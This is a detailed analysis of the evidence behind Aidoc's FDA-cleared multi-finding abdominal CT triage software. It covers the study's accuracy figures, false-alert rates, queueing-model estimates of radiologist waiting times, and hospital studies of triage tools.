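The summary does not say whether Aidoc fixed the thresholds before running the study. If it chose them after seeing the results, the reported sensitivity and specificity are probably slightly too high, because thresholds chosen to fit one set of scans usually work less well on another. The choice of thresholds does not affect the AUC.

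Aidoc lists positive and negative predictive value and likelihood ratios among the measures it assessed but reports none of them, although it reported all of them for the predicate. The conclusion also contains a stray mention of pulmonary embolism. The same wording appeared earlier in the FDA's *510(k) Summary Aidoc Medical, Ltd.'s Briefcase-Triage* (2025), the document for the aortic dissection flag. The error does not affect the results.

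### Time to notification

The software took an average of 45 seconds to send a flag, with a 95% confidence interval of 43.4 to 46.5 seconds. The median was 38.1 seconds, so a minority of slow cases pulled the average up.

The predicate took only 10.7 seconds, and the middle half of its times fell within a 0.4-second range, compared with a 24.7-second range for the multi-triage device. The multi-triage device looks for 11 findings instead of one, which may account for some of the difference, but Aidoc does not explain it. Aidoc's later four-finding device took 49.9 seconds, longer than the 11-finding device, so the number of findings cannot be the whole explanation.

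Aidoc still describes the times as similar and concludes that clinicians may get the same benefit from both products. This is reasonable, since another 34 seconds would make no noticeable difference to a patient who waits 80 minutes.

The bigger problem is that the measured time excludes any delay before the software fetches the scan and after the notification reaches the radiologist's computer. When the notification arrives, the radiologist may be halfway through another scan, on the phone or away from the desk. The study did not measure how long flags went unopened or how much sooner any patient got a diagnosis.

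Aidoc timed only correct flags, although false flags also interrupt radiologists. The accuracy results imply 1,538 correct flags, but the timing table has 1,523, and the summary does not explain the difference of 15.

### Why hospital results may differ

The choice of scans can change sensitivity and specificity, although having equal numbers of positive and negative scans does not in itself change either. The summary does not explain how Aidoc selected the scans. If Aidoc found its positive scans by searching radiologists' reports, a common method, the test would contain few cases that the original radiologist had overlooked, which are the cases in which a flag could help most.

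A large study of two older Aidoc products shows how much the mix of cases can matter. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues, 2026) covers two years of use at the 17 facilities of Emory University's health system. One product flags blood clots in the lungs on scans ordered to look for them, and the study included 30,678 of these scans. The other looks for unexpected clots on scans ordered for other reasons, and the study included 37,191 of those.

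The first product caught 86.8% of clots, compared with 94.9% in the study Aidoc had submitted to the FDA. The second caught 73.5%, compared with 89.7% in its FDA study. Specificity was above 99% for both products, higher than in either FDA study.

The first product found 99.3% of saddle clots, which lie across the point where the main lung artery divides, but only 72.9% of clots in the smallest branches counted. It also found 89.7% of fresh clots and 65.3% of older ones. The same software would therefore show much higher sensitivity in a test of large, fresh clots than in a test of small, old ones. Sensitivity could also differ between a burst appendix and a slightly swollen one, or between a displaced pelvic fracture and a hairline crack, but Aidoc's summary has no results by severity for any of the 11 findings.

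The Emory figures also have weaknesses. The researchers treated the findings in radiologists' reports as the correct answers and used a language model to extract them. Radiologists had seen the software's flags when they wrote those reports, which probably made the software look better than it was. The analysis of the first product also left out 8,127 scans that the reports described as suboptimal and 1,685 with an uncertain result.

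Other factors might have made the fall in sensitivity look larger than it was. The hospitals may have used a different version of the software from the one the FDA reviewed, and a stricter threshold alone could lower sensitivity and raise specificity. Mansuri and colleagues call the comparison illustrative for reasons like these. The multi-triage device is also newer and uses a foundation model. Still, the results are a reason to expect sensitivity somewhat below 97% in hospitals, and they suggest specificity may not fall as much.

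### Contrast, subgroups and the correct answers

Aidoc tested the device on scans with and without contrast, but the summary does not give the number of scans of each kind or separate results for them. According to a footnote, each finding had its own inclusion criteria, which the summary does not list. Some findings may have been tested on few or no scans without contrast.

Whether a scan uses contrast matters for injuries to the spleen, liver and kidneys. A tear stands out on a contrast scan because the surrounding tissue brightens and the damaged part does not. Without contrast, the two can look almost the same. A hospital could reasonably expect 99% sensitivity for spleen injury on the kind of scan that made up most of the test, but would not know what to expect on the other kind. Doctors usually look for renal stones without contrast, however, and bright contrast in the urinary tract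 can hide a stone.

The FDA may have seen these results. The regulation, reproduced on Innolitics' *BriefCase-Triage* page, requires a test set with enough cases from important subgroups to estimate performance in each. It also requires the labelling to summarise results by factors such as disease stage and imaging equipment. Hospitals that buy the software should therefore get more detail than the public summary contains, and contrast use is an obvious thing to ask about.

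The study measured how well the software agreed with three experienced radiologists, who are a stronger standard than a single routine report. But the radiologists judged only images, and their readings can be wrong. A surgeon who operates on a patient with suspected intestinal ischemia sometimes finds healthy bowel, or finds dead bowel that the scan did not show. The summary also omits how the radiologists settled disagreements. If Aidoc dropped the scans on which they could not agree, the remaining scans would be easier than those in ordinary practice.

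### The case for accepting this kind of study

Aidoc did the testing that the FDA normally expects for triage software. Innolitics' *Reference Guide for Testing Expectations for AI/ML-Enabled SaMD* lists the expected measures as sensitivity, specificity and time to notification.

Choosing the scans, rather than using consecutive ones, let Aidoc collect enough cases of rare conditions and have senior radiologists check each one. Spleen injuries, for example, are rare outside trauma centres. If one scan in 500 showed one, a figure chosen only for illustration, Aidoc would need about 70,000 consecutive scans to collect 140 cases. Experts could not carefully label that many scans for 11 findings. The Emory researchers covered nearly 68,000 scans only by relying on existing reports.

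Testing the software alone also makes the result easier to interpret. In a study with radiologists, the result depends partly on how attentive they are, because they can compensate for poor software or ignore good software. A standalone study shows whether the software detects the condition, which it must do for a change in the reading order to help patients. It also lets the maker compare five thresholds on the same scans, which would be difficult in a working hospital.

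Because radiologists still read every scan, a miss should also do little harm, as long as they read unflagged scans as carefully as before. The study involved no radiologists, so it could not test whether they do.

Few radiology products have been through more demanding tests. Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025), in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, reviewed the summaries of 717 devices and found prospective testing, in which researchers collect new cases as they occur, for 5% and testing with a human user for 8%. Evidence of benefit to patients is rarer still, according to another article, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

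Aidoc's study is good evidence that the software can recognise the 11 findings on scans like those in the test, but it does not establish whether patients get a diagnosis sooner. That also depends on the length of the queue, the number of radiologists on duty and how quickly they respond to a flag. This limitation is normal for the field. *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023) notes that most evaluations of triage software measure accuracy and leave the time saved unclear. It proposes calculating the wait with a queueing model that treats radiologists as servers and scans as customers.

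## Calculating false alerts and waiting times

A hospital can use the accuracy figures in Aidoc's study to estimate how many flags would be correct and how much they would shorten waiting times, if it knows how common each finding is and how busy its radiologists are.

### How many flags are correct

The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that are correct, depends on sensitivity (Se), specificity (Sp) and prevalence (π):

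$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\pi\,\text{Se}}{\pi\,\text{Se} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{Sp})}$$

The numerator is the share of all scans that get a correct flag. The denominator adds the share that get a false one.

In the earlier example of appendicitis at 2% prevalence, the formula gives about 48% as the share of flags that are correct at the default setting. The share is lower for rarer findings. If 0.5% of scans show intestinal ischemia, 0.48% of all scans get a correct flag and 3.7% get a false one, so only about 12% of those flags are correct.

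Both prevalences are assumptions, one for a fairly common emergency and the other for a rare one. True prevalence differs between hospitals, and between an emergency department and an outpatient clinic that share a scanner. The table shows the PPV at the default setting for a range of prevalences.

| Finding | 0.5% prevalence | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small bowel obstruction | 11% | 20% | 33% | 56% |
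| Intestinal ischemia and/or pneumatosis | 12% | 21% | 35% | 58% |
| Appendicitis | 19% | 31% | 48% | 70% |
| Spleen injury | 26% | 41% | 59% | 79% |
| Large bowel obstruction | 40% | 57% | 73% | 87% |

Roughly half of the flags are correct when the prevalence equals the false-positive rate, which is the share of scans without the finding that the software wrongly flags. For ischemia that rate is 3.7%, which is probably far higher than the share of scans that show ischemia in most hospitals.

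These percentages are rough because a small change in specificity has a large effect on them. The confidence interval for ischemia's specificity is 91.5% to 98.8%, which gives a PPV between 5% and 29% at 0.5% prevalence. The values for large bowel obstruction are high because only one of 135 negative scans was falsely flagged. A second false flag would have lowered the PPV at 0.5% prevalence from 40% to 25%.

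The FDA (2025) published a PPV of 24.7% for the predicate, the aortic dissection flag. In the test itself, about 90% of the predicate's flags were correct, because 40% of the scans showed a dissection, so Aidoc must have recalculated the PPV for a lower prevalence. Working backwards from the published PPV gives a prevalence of about 2.5%. At that prevalence, a finding with the multi-triage device's average accuracy would have a PPV of about 51%, twice the predicate's.

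The share of alerts that are correct can depend more on the mix of patients than on the software. AuntMinnie's *AI-driven triage alerts in the ED deemed 'effective safety net'* describes a study of emergency head scans in which software flagged 133 of 682 scans for bleeding, 46 of them wrongly. The software's specificity was about 92%, lower than for any of Aidoc's 11 findings, but 65% of its flags were correct because about one scan in seven showed a bleed.

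A hospital can also raise the PPV by choosing a stricter threshold. In 10,000 scans, 50 of which show ischemia, the default setting would catch 48 cases and produce about 370 false flags. The most specific setting would catch 45 cases and produce about 75 false flags, increasing the PPV from 12% to 38%. The estimate of 75 is uncertain because it also comes from one false flag in the test.

A PPV of 12% may still be acceptable for a condition that can kill bowel within hours. The radiologist has to read the scan anyway, so a false flag mostly changes when they read it. Patients whose scans are pushed back by a false flag wait longer. Radiologists may also come to trust the flags less.

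### Eleven tests on every scan

The software checks each scan for all 11 findings, so a scan with none of them has 11 chances of a false flag. If the errors were independent, the chance of getting no false flag would be the product of the 11 specificities:

$$0.985 \times 0.957 \times 0.978 \times \dots \times 0.964 \approx 0.76$$

About 24% of these clean scans would then get at least one false flag, although the average false-positive rate for a single finding is 2.4%.

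The errors could instead overlap completely. Abscess has the highest false-positive rate, 4.3%. If every scan with a false flag for another finding also had one for abscess, only 4.3% of clean scans would get any false flag. If no scan got two false flags, the share would be the sum of the 11 rates, 26.6%. Assuming independence therefore gives a result close to the worst case.

The range depends heavily on the setting:

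| Setting | Clean scans with a false flag if errors overlap fully | If errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| AOP1, most sensitive | 13% | 56% |
| AOP2 | 10% | 31% |
| Default | 4% | 24% |
| AOP3 | 8% | 16% |
| AOP4, most specific | 1.4% | 3.5% |

(With full overlap, AOP3 looks worse than the default because its threshold for abscess is looser.)

The figures for the most specific setting are probably too low. Seven of the 11 findings had no false flags at that setting, but each test had only 126 to 140 negative scans. If the true false-positive rate for each of the seven were 0.5%, the figure that assumes independence would rise from 3.5% to about 7%.

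False alerts for different findings probably fall somewhere between full overlap and independence. Some causes of error affect several findings at once. A metal implant or patient movement can spoil a whole scan, and inflammation low in the abdomen could trigger flags for appendicitis, diverticulitis and abscess together. A weakness in a shared encoder would also affect several findings. Other causes are more specific. For example, a harmless line in the pelvic bone can look like a fracture, but it does not affect whether a kidney looks torn.

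The FDA summary doesn't give enough information to calculate how many clean scans would get a false flag, because the 11 specificities come from different sets of scans rather than one group of clean scans. Aidoc could find out by running all 11 tests on the same clean scans and counting how many got a flag. It already has some clean scans, since the summary lists "fully negative" scans among the negative cases.

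Overlap among the errors does not change the total number of false notifications, because the software sends a separate one for each suspected finding. At the default setting, 90 clean scans would produce about 24 false notifications on average. These would fall on about 21 scans if the errors were independent, or on about four scans, with roughly six each, if they overlapped fully. Moving four scans up the queue would delay other patients much less than moving 21.

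The 14-finding package adds more tests. If it uses the version of the aortic dissection flag that the FDA cleared in May 2025, the independent figure for scans with contrast rises from 24% to about 29%.

Aidoc argues on its product page that high specificity means a scan at the top of the list "most likely belongs there". That also depends on prevalence and on how much the false alerts for different findings overlap. Suppose that 10% of scans show one of the 11 findings and the software catches 97% of them. If the false alerts overlapped fully, the software would flag about 14% of all scans, and 71% of those would show a finding. If the errors were independent, it would flag 31% of scans and fewer than a third of those would show one, so Aidoc's claim would hold only in the first case.

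### Aidoc's claim of ten times fewer false alerts

In its January announcement, Aidoc claimed "roughly an order-of-magnitude reduction in false alerts" compared with "best-in-class, single-condition solutions". On its product page, Aidoc makes the same claim but compares the device with "prior generation point solutions", which could be a much weaker standard. Neither page names the comparison products or gives their false-alert rates. When Aidoc announced the submission in 2025, it said CARE limits false positives but gave no comparison. The FDA summary does not compare the device's false alerts with those of other products.

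Published test results allow a rough check. The predicate's false-positive rate was 7.2%, three times the multi-triage device's average of 2.4%. FDA scientists have also collected results for other triage software. *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2024) found an average specificity of 89% across 82 cleared devices. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) averaged results for 12 devices that flag large blocked arteries in the brain and 12 that flag bleeding there. Aidoc's older flag for pulmonary embolism had a specificity of 89.9%, according to *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025).

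| Single-condition software | False-positive rate in testing | Compared with 2.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 devices for bleeding in the brain (average) | 6.6% | 2.7 times |
| The predicate, for aortic dissection | 7.2% | 3.0 times |
| 12 devices for blocked brain arteries (average) | 8.6% | 3.6 times |
| Aidoc's older flag for pulmonary embolism | 10.1% | 4.2 times |
| 82 cleared triage devices (average) | 11% | 4.6 times |

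On these figures, the multi-triage device raises roughly a third to a fifth as many false alerts per finding as the older software, which is an improvement if the test sets were equally hard. A tenfold reduction would require the older software to have a false-positive rate of 24%, or a specificity of 76%. That is below the 80% goal Aidoc set for its own devices and too low for a product described as best in class.

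Aidoc could have reached a factor of ten in other ways. At its most specific setting, the device had a false-positive rate of about 0.3%, roughly a twentieth of the predicate's rate at its default setting. But the device also misses about 8% of cases at that setting, and the predicate has a strict setting too, with a false-positive rate of 2.3%. Comparing the two strict settings gives a factor of seven.

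Aidoc may also have compared the device with 11 separate tools running together. If each tool had a false-positive rate of 11% and their errors were independent, 72% of clean scans would get at least one false flag. The multi-triage device would be ten times better if it wrongly flagged about 7% of clean scans, which is within the possible range of 4% to 27%. Aidoc has not published the figure that would confirm this.

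These ratios are imperfect because they rely on test results for products that look for different conditions on different scans. In the Emory study, two older Aidoc products had false-positive rates below 1% in use, far lower than in their FDA tests. A tenfold reduction from that level would mean a rate below 0.1%, which is too low to demonstrate in a test with about 140 negative scans per finding.

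### A worklist with two classes of scan

*Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* starts with the simplest version of its queueing model, in which one radiologist reads every scan, scans arrive at random, and reading times vary around an average that is the same whether or not the scan has a finding.

Suppose a radiologist takes ten minutes on average to read a scan, and 4.8 scans arrive per hour. The radiologist is then busy for 48 minutes of every hour, or 80% of the time.

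Without flags, the radiologist reads scans in order of arrival. A new scan has to wait for any reading in progress. There is an 80% chance that the radiologist is busy, and the current reading then has another ten minutes to run on average. (The remainder is ten minutes and not five because a new scan is more likely to arrive during a long reading than a short one.) That makes 8 minutes on average. The new scan must also wait for those already in the queue. If the average wait is *W* minutes, the queue holds 0.08*W* scans on average, since 0.08 scans arrive per minute. They take 0.8*W* minutes to read. So

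$$W = 8 + 0.8W, \qquad W = \frac{8}{0.2} = 40 \text{ minutes}$$

Now suppose that the software flags 20% of scans. The radiologist finishes the scan in hand and then reads any flagged scans before the others. Flagged scans take up 16% of the radiologist's time (20% of 80%). A new flagged scan waits only for the reading in progress and for other flagged scans ahead of it:

$$W_F = 8 + 0.16W_F, \qquad W_F = \frac{8}{0.84} \approx 9.5 \text{ minutes}$$

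An unflagged scan waits for the reading in progress and for everything ahead of it. Flagged scans that arrive during its wait also overtake it. Its wait is made up of four parts:

$$W_U = 8 + 0.16W_F + 0.64W_U + 0.16W_U, \qquad W_U = \frac{9.5}{0.2} \approx 47.6 \text{ minutes}$$

The terms after the 8 minutes represent the flagged scans already waiting, the unflagged scans ahead, and the flagged scans that arrive later. Mastrianni and colleagues' formulas for several priority classes give the same two waiting times.

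Flagged scans wait about 30 minutes less than before, and the rest wait about 8 minutes more. The average over all scans is still 40 minutes (0.2 × 9.5 + 0.8 × 47.6), because changing the order does not give the radiologist more time. Random flags would produce the same waits, so patients benefit overall only if the flags go to those who need an early reading.

### How the flagged share and the workload change the result

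With the radiologist still busy 80% of the time, the waits change with the share of scans that the software flags:

| Share flagged | Average wait, flagged | Average wait, unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 40 minutes |
| 5% | 8.3 minutes | 41.7 minutes |
| 10% | 8.7 minutes | 43.5 minutes |
| 20% | 9.5 minutes | 47.6 minutes |
| 30% | 10.5 minutes | 52.6 minutes |
| 50% | 13.3 minutes | 66.7 minutes |

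Extra flags do little harm to flagged patients, even when half of the scans are flagged. Most of the harm falls on unflagged patients, so a radiologist who follows up only on flagged patients might never notice that the threshold is too loose.

A flagged share of 20% is plausible for emergency scans, since the software in the head CT study that AuntMinnie reported flagged 19.5%. But radiologists who read abdominal CT usually also read other scans, which the multi-triage device does not analyse. If abdominal scans made up a quarter of the worklist and the software flagged 20% of them, only 5% of the whole worklist would be flagged. The delay for patients without a flag would be less than two minutes.

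The radiologist's workload affects the time saved even more. If the radiologist is busy half the time, the average wait without flags is 10 minutes, and flagging 20% of scans cuts it to 5.6 minutes for those scans. If the radiologist is busy 90% of the time, the average wait without flags is 90 minutes. Flagging the same share cuts the wait to 11 minutes for flagged scans but raises it to about 110 minutes for the others.

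The absolute waiting times also depend on how much reading times vary. If every scan took exactly ten minutes, all of these waits would be half as long, but their proportions would stay the same.

The model also assumes that departments would read scans in order of arrival without the software. *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* notes that many institutions still do, and that the urgency information on scan requests is often incomplete or ambiguous. A department that already sorts its scans well by urgency has less to gain from the software.

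### Missed cases and the choice of setting

When the software misses a finding, the scan stays with the unflagged ones, and flagged scans that arrived later are read first. In the example with 20% flagged, the patient waits 47.6 minutes on average, compared with 40 minutes without the software. A miss therefore does some harm even if the radiologist reads the unflagged scan as carefully as ever.

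Thompson and colleagues (2024) include misses by averaging over all patients with the finding:

$$W_D = \text{Se} \times W_F + (1-\text{Se}) \times W_U$$

With 97% sensitivity and 20% of scans flagged, patients with a finding would wait an average of 10.7 minutes, about 29 minutes less than without the software. Of every 100 such patients, 97 would wait about half an hour less, and the three whose findings the software misses would wait nearly eight minutes longer.

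The formula also helps in choosing a setting. The next table assumes that 10% of scans show one of the 11 findings, that the radiologist is busy 80% of the time, and that the hospital uses the same setting for every finding. It ignores cases in which a false flag for one condition speeds up the reading of a scan with another condition that the software missed.

| Setting | How errors overlap | Share flagged | Average wait with a finding | Average wait, unflagged |
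|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive | Fully | 21% | 10.2 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Most sensitive | Independent | 61% | 16.4 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Default | Fully | 14% | 10.0 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Default | Independent | 31% | 11.9 minutes | 53 minutes |
| Most specific | Fully | 10% | 11.5 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Most specific | Independent | 12% | 11.7 minutes | 44 minutes |

The most sensitive setting never gives the shortest average wait, even for patients with a finding. It catches more of them, but they then wait behind more false alerts. If errors are independent, the most specific setting does slightly better than the default for patients with a finding, and patients without one wait nine minutes less. If errors overlap heavily, the default is better for patients with a finding. A hospital would need to know how much the errors overlap to choose well.

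Average waiting time counts every minute equally, but delay matters more for some of these conditions than for others. A hospital might reasonably accept a longer average wait to avoid missing a few cases of ischemia. It could also set a loose alert threshold for ischemia and keep the one for diverticulitis strict.

### The FDA scientists' research

Scientists at the FDA have been developing this kind of model since at least 2023 and have published the software, called QuCAD, for anyone to use. The model in their 2024 paper accounts for several radiologists, urgent interruptions by other doctors, and different reading times for scans with and without a finding. It also assumes that the radiologist stops reading as soon as a flag arrives and returns to the interrupted scan later.

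That assumption favours flagged patients. In the example with 20% flagged, their average wait would fall from 9.5 minutes to 1.9, while the others would wait 49.5 minutes. In practice, many radiologists would rather finish the scan in front of them. (Mastrianni and colleagues present a pair of formulas for two classes without interruptions, but those formulas actually give the results with interruptions.)

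The 2024 paper calculates that typical triage software, with 95% sensitivity and 89% specificity, saves patients with the condition about 36 minutes of waiting. This assumes 10% prevalence and one radiologist who is busy 80% of the time and takes ten minutes per reading. Elsewhere the paper gives a saving of about an hour for a similarly busy clinic. That is impossible with ten-minute readings, because patients would wait only 40 minutes without the software.

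Thompson and colleagues (2025) compared the model with records from the University of Chicago, where Aidoc's older software flagged pulmonary embolism. They estimated arrival and reading times from 527,234 records of scans that radiologists had closed. In the whole worklist, 0.3% of scans showed an embolism. They adjusted the software's false-positive rate from about 10% of the scans it analysed to about 0.2% of the whole worklist.

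For three radiologists, the model predicted a saving of 29.6 minutes during working hours and 2.1 minutes at other times. Both predictions were compatible with the change the researchers measured. The predicted saving was larger during working hours because the workload was heavier. Based on the paper's figures, three radiologists would have been busy about 95% of the time then, compared with about 64% at nights and weekends.

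This agreement is encouraging, but the records did not show how many radiologists were available, and staff told the researchers there were usually three or four. With four, the model predicts almost no time saved during working hours, so the match depends on assuming there were three. The researchers also had to exclude 5,327 of 16,579 scans because the recorded completion time was later than the report. The study does support the model's main lesson, that adding or removing one radiologist can decide whether triage software saves any time.

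Mastrianni and colleagues extended the model to several conditions and several triage devices at once, which is closer to the multi-triage device. Their main examples involve a blocked brain artery and two kinds of brain bleeding. With software for the blocked artery alone, patients with that condition waited less than they would have without any software, and patients with a bleed waited longer. Adding software for one kind of bleeding cut those patients' wait to less than it would have been without any software, with little effect on patients with a blocked artery. Patients with the other kind of bleeding, for which there was no software, waited considerably longer.

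The paper also compares two ways of handling flags. A department can put all flagged scans in one group and read them in order of arrival, or it can rank them by condition. Ranking makes little difference when flags are few, even though the multi-triage device's flags range from mild diverticulitis to dying bowel. If 5% of scans had a flag for one of the most urgent findings and 15% had another flag, the radiologist would reach the two groups after an average of 8.3 and 9.9 minutes, compared with 9.5 minutes for a single group. Ranking matters more if the software flags half of the worklist.

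Nobody has tested the extended model against hospital data. It also assumes that the devices make independent errors, which may not be true for 11 findings that share a foundation model.

### Whether other patients wait longer

The FDA summary for the multi-triage device, like the one for the predicate, states that no case is deprioritized. That is true of the software, which does not change the worklist.

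The summary also says that a flagged scan "receives attention earlier" than it would without the software. If other patients are ahead in the queue, the radiologist can read the flagged scan earlier only by making them wait longer. Both statements can be true of patients' actual waits if the radiologist would otherwise have been idle or if the hospital brings in someone else to read flagged scans, but not on a busy night with one radiologist. Mastrianni and colleagues, writing as FDA staff, conclude that triage software delays patients whom it does not prioritize, including some with urgent conditions. They argue that an assessment of benefits and risks should count those patients.

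The multi-triage device does not look for acute pancreatitis or an inflamed gallbladder, so patients with either condition would wait nearly eight minutes longer on average in the example with 20% flagged. Some of their scans would be read sooner because of a false flag for something else, such as an abscess. Mastrianni and colleagues saw the same effect in their model, in which false flags for one kind of bleeding sped up the reading of another.

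The trade-off is still favourable in most of these examples because each flagged patient gains more time than each unflagged patient loses. The ratio of time gained to time lost equals the number of unflagged scans divided by the number of flagged ones, so it is four to one when 20% are flagged. The delays would then cancel the benefit only if there were four urgent patients without a flag for every urgent patient with one, assuming that a minute matters equally to all of them. The ratio falls to about 2.2 when 31% are flagged, and when 61% are flagged, an unflagged patient loses more time than a flagged one gains.

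These figures assume that the software does not slow the radiologist down. If 20% of scans are flagged and dealing with the notification adds one minute to each, the radiologist would be busy 81.6% of the time instead of 80%. The average wait would rise from 47.6 to 55 minutes for unflagged scans, and from 40 to 46 minutes for all patients. When a radiologist has little time to spare, an extra minute on each flagged scan can delay the other patients about as much as the change in reading order does.

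## Studies in hospitals and with readers

As of early December 2026, 11 months after the clearance, nobody appears to have published a study of the multi-triage device or the 14-finding package in hospital use. Aidoc's product page describes real-world impact as the goal, but the only clinical evidence it offers is the accuracy study from the FDA submission. The page also mentions 60 million patient cases a year, a figure that covers all of Aidoc's software.

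Aidoc's newest clinical results are for First Read, an investigational tool that drafts radiology reports, rather than for its triage software. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) describes the preliminary study, which Aidoc released on 30 November. Specialists rated reports on more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays without knowing which reports First Read had helped to write. They found discrepancies that probably mattered clinically in 2.4% of the CT reports written with the tool and 4.4% of those written without it. Triage software is supposed to change when a radiologist looks at a scan, so this result about the content of reports has little bearing on waiting times.

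More evidence may come from the Diagnostic AI Consortium, which 12 US health systems formed with Aidoc in August. Its members plan to share evidence and lessons about governance, according to Imaging Technology News' *Healthcare Systems, Aidoc Create Diagnostic AI Consortium* (2026). Aidoc would then be a partner in research on the kind of product it sells.

For now, the best available evidence comes from triage software that looks for a single finding, usually bleeding in the brain or pulmonary embolism.

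### Randomised and controlled studies

*A Prospective Randomized Clinical Trial for Measuring Radiology Study Reporting Time* (2020) measured the effect of flags by showing radiologists only some of them. The software analysed 620 emergency head scans and classified 122 as showing bleeding. Radiologists received a flag for 66 of those but not for the other 56. The average time from the end of the scan to the first report was 73 minutes with a flag and 132 minutes without one.

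A saving of 59 minutes is large, but the trial was too small to measure it precisely. Turnaround times varied so much that the standard deviations (143 and 193 minutes) were larger than the averages, which usually means a few very long waits raised the averages substantially. The researchers also used a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. The usual two-sided test, applied to their published figures, gives a p-value of about 0.06, just above the conventional limit of 0.05. The true saving could plausibly be anything from nothing to two hours.

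Trials like this are hard to run once a hospital relies on the flags. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* reports a trial of stroke software at four centres in the Houston area. The investigators decided against randomising individual patients because they feared that doctors who did not know whether an alert would come might treat patients worse. Instead they used a stepped-wedge design, in which centres start using the software one after another in random order. A hospital network could introduce the multi-triage device the same way and compare waiting times before and after each site's start date.

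The newest controlled study, *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), is from Singapore. Eight radiologists read 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival. After a four-week break, they read the same X-rays in an order set by software, which also helped them write the reports. Average turnaround time fell from 876 minutes to 82.

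The main cause of that improvement was faster reporting. The median time from opening an X-ray to finishing the report fell from two minutes to about half a minute. Triage cannot explain most of the improvement, because average turnaround also fell from 826 minutes to 88 for X-rays that the software classed as normal, which triage puts last. Triage probably explains why radiologists in the second session finished the 28 critical X-rays after 42 minutes on average, about half the time for normal ones. The researchers measured turnaround from the start of a reading session, not from the end of the scan, so none of these figures is a patient's waiting time.

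### Before-and-after studies of pulmonary embolism

Most hospital studies compare turnaround times before and after the software arrived. The University of Chicago study, which the previous section used to check the queueing model, is one of the larger ones. Thompson and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,694 scans from the 23 months before the hospital introduced Aidoc's embolism flag and 6,558 from the 29 months after. These are the turnaround times for patients who had an embolism:

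| | Average before | Average after | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 68.9 minutes | 46.7 minutes | 35.4 minutes | 22.4 minutes |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 minutes | 42.0 minutes | 24.7 minutes | 26.0 minutes |

During working hours, patients got their reports an average of 22 minutes sooner with the software (95% confidence interval 6 to 39 minutes). The longest waits shrank the most. One patient in 40 waited more than 425 minutes before the software was introduced, compared with more than 199 minutes afterwards. Outside working hours, the average saving was less than three minutes, which could easily be due to chance, and the median wait rose slightly.

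As in most before-and-after studies, other things changed between the two periods. The hospital introduced the software around the end of 2019, so nearly all of the second period fell during the COVID-19 pandemic. The share of scans that showed an embolism rose from 13.3% to 16.2%, and outpatients became a smaller share of the patients. Some of the 22-minute difference may reflect this change in workload. But night and weekend times hardly changed, and they would probably have fallen too if the whole department had become faster.

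Thompson and colleagues wanted to explain why earlier studies disagreed. They cite five studies, led by Schmuelling (2021), Batra (2023), Rothenberg (2023), Topff (2023) and Savage (2024). The first three looked at scans ordered to check for an embolism, and the last two looked at unexpected clots on scans ordered for other reasons.

| Study | Type of embolism | Change in turnaround time | Statistically significant? |
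|---|---|---|---|
| Schmuelling | Suspected | 7 minutes shorter on average | No |
| Batra | Suspected | About 12 minutes shorter on average | Yes |
| Rothenberg | Suspected | From 52.1 to 44.0 minutes on average | No |
| Thompson, working hours | Suspected | From 68.9 to 46.7 minutes on average | Yes |
| Thompson, other times | Suspected | From 44.8 to 42.0 minutes on average | No |
| Topff | Unexpected | Median from 7,772 to 148 minutes | Not given |
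| Savage | Unexpected | No clear change | No |

For suspected embolism, all of the changes are in the same direction and most are small. The software may have had an effect even in the hospitals where the change was not significant, because a true saving of eight minutes is hard to detect when individual waits range from a few minutes to several hours.

Batra's team also measured waiting time and reading time separately. According to AuntMinnie's *AI-assisted tool cuts CTPA report turnaround, exam wait times* (2023), reports arrived about 13 minutes sooner, and the wait before a radiologist started on the scan fell by about 12 minutes. The trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging adds that reading time did not change significantly. One would expect this if the software affects only the order in which radiologists read scans.

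In Topff's study, cancer patients with an unexpected clot typically waited more than five days for a report on a routine scan before the software was introduced, and about two and a half hours afterwards. But Savage's team tested the same idea on contrast scans of the chest or abdomen, which are the closest to those the multi-triage device analyses, and found no clear change.

### Why the time saved varies so much

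Workload is part of the explanation, because in the queueing model one radiologist more or less can determine whether the software saves any time. For nights and weekends in Chicago, the predicted saving would have been nearly an hour with slightly fewer scans and one fewer radiologist. Thompson and colleagues add that the large academic centres that publish such studies often have more staff than smaller hospitals, or already have another way of sorting scans. The published results may understate what a short-staffed hospital would gain.

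The kind of patient also matters. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* reports the delay before a radiologist viewed each of 8,723 head scans at an academic medical centre that used Aidoc's flag for bleeding in the brain.

| Patient's location | Flagged scans | Median delay, unflagged | Median delay, flagged | Average delay, unflagged | Average delay, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
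| Emergency | 201 | 16 minutes | 14 minutes | 85 minutes | 72 minutes |
| Inpatient | 1,457 | 298 minutes | 298 minutes | 390 minutes | 352 minutes |
| Outpatient | 39 | 326 minutes | 35 minutes | 674 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Other | 132 | 14 minutes | 18 minutes | 167 minutes | 109 minutes |

Radiologists were already viewing half of the emergency scans within about a quarter of an hour, so a flag could not save much time. Outpatient scans waited for hours, but the flagged ones waited about a tenth as long on average. The software flagged 41% of inpatient scans. Many of those were probably repeat scans of bleeds that doctors already knew about, which would explain why the flags made no difference to the median wait.

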